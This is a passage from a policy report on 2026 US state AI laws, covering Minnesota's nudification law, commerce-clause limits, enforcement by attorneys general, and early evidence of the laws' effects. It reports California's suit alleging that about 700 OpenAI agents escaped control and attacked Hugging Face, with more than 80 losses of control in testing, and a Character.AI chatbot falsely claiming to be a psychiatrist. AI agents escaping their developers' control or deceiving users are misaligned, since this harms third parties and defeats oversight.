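That appeals court had already been strict about delay. In February it let Minnesota keep enforcing its 2023 law on political deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). The law therefore remains in force for a reason that has little to do with its wording, although similar laws elsewhere have lost in court.

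xAI's speech argument is stronger than its record so far suggests. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), an opinion piece that is very critical of the company, compares HF 1606 with Minnesota's older law against sharing intimate images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020 because legislators had limited it carefully. It required intent and a lack of consent, and it exempted material such as journalism. HF 1606 has none of those limits.

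The Minnesota law's definition of intimate parts also includes the inner thigh, so a woman who uploads a photograph of herself in a sundress and asks for a bikini instead could cause xAI to break the law, which is hard to defend as protecting her. In its motion to dismiss, the state replies that xAI can't assert other people's rights and that the law's focus on child sexual abuse material and revenge pornography is constitutional, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026).

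Minnesota's legislators could fix the worst of this by adding an exception for consent, though companies would then need a way to verify it, as Utah's law requires. Legislators have good reason to act before an appeals court rules, because if the court strikes down the whole law, the state will also lose the parts that almost nobody objects to.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts read this as a limit on state laws even where Congress has not acted. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), it also may not place a burden on interstate commerce that clearly exceeds the local benefit.

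AI companies can argue that a rule in one large state effectively governs the whole country. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. The Court rejected the idea that a law is invalid merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere.

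None of the AI rulings above was decided on interstate commerce grounds. Most of the new laws treat local and outside companies alike, so a challenger would have to show an excessive burden on interstate commerce. That will be difficult if a company can vary its product by state, as xAI now does for Minnesota. The objection is stronger against laws on frontier models, because a developer can't train a separate model for Illinois. But the Illinois act mostly requires documents, reports and audits, and large developers already produce much of this for California.

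### Attorneys general and older laws

States can sue AI companies without an AI statute. Every state bans unfair or deceptive business practices in some form, and attorneys general are already using such laws and professional licensing laws, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). In Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI, for example, the complaint describes a chatbot called "Emilie" that claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London and practiced psychiatry for seven years. Florida's suit against OpenAI presumably also relies on older law, since the state's AI "bill of rights" failed.

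California Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the most important of these cases on November 16, when he sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved about 700 AI agents over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack foreseeable and alleges that OpenAI didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

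The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with public rights. It alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising strict controls on its experiments. OpenAI has said it is building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

California is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court counted only 80 incidents as violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted every customer the company misled, the total could reach billions. The court orders the state is seeking may matter more than the money, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models.

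The complaint's caption doesn't cite SB 53, California's own frontier AI law, which may not cover an escape that injures nobody. Older law is more flexible but less predictable for companies, and it works best when a company has made a promise that turns out to be false.

The older approach also makes it hard for the state to get information. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages, and alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. A stronger duty to report incidents would have given the state that information without a subpoena. The frontier laws could also make later deception cases easier, because an attorney general can compare a developer's conduct with the promises in its published safety framework.

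### Have the laws changed anything yet?

xAI says it disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added restrictions specific to the state, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. It also reported blocking or otherwise moderating over 10% more image-editing prompts from Minnesota. This is good evidence that a large penalty can change a product within weeks. But the figures come from a company trying to show a court that the law burdens it, and they don't show how many fewer people became victims. Some users may simply have moved to another tool.

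There is less evidence about the other laws. Some companies were slow to provide the detection tools that California's labeling law required. Instacart ended its pricing experiments after a published test, before any state's ban on surveillance pricing took effect.

There is no good evidence yet that any of the summer's laws has reduced harm. To test this, researchers would need to compare states with and without a law, before and after it took effect. Suppose schools in Minnesota reported 100 fake nude images in the year before its ban and 70 in the year after, while reports in Wisconsin, without that ban, fell from 100 to 90. Something other than the ban would seem to have reduced cases in both states, so the ban could plausibly account for 20 of Minnesota's 30 fewer cases. Neither state appears to collect such figures consistently.

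Pricing would be easier to study. Volunteers in Maryland and Virginia could order the same groceries at the same moment, as Consumer Reports did with Instacart, to see whether prices vary less between shoppers in Maryland.

Rhode Island's HB 7350 requires chatbot operators to report each year how often their safety protocols activated, and Colorado's HB 1263 also requires annual reports, according to Taft's *The Big Long List of U.S. AI Laws* (2026). A rise in crisis referrals could mean that more users are in distress or that the software has become better at detecting distress. Researchers would learn more if they also knew whether users contacted the crisis line.

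Colorado's attorney general must also report every January, starting in 2028, how many cases the office has brought under SB 189 and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time. This requirement is in the same subsection as the rule that gives companies a warning and 60 days to fix a violation, and the whole subsection expires on January 1, 2030. Unless legislators extend it, the state will get only two reports.
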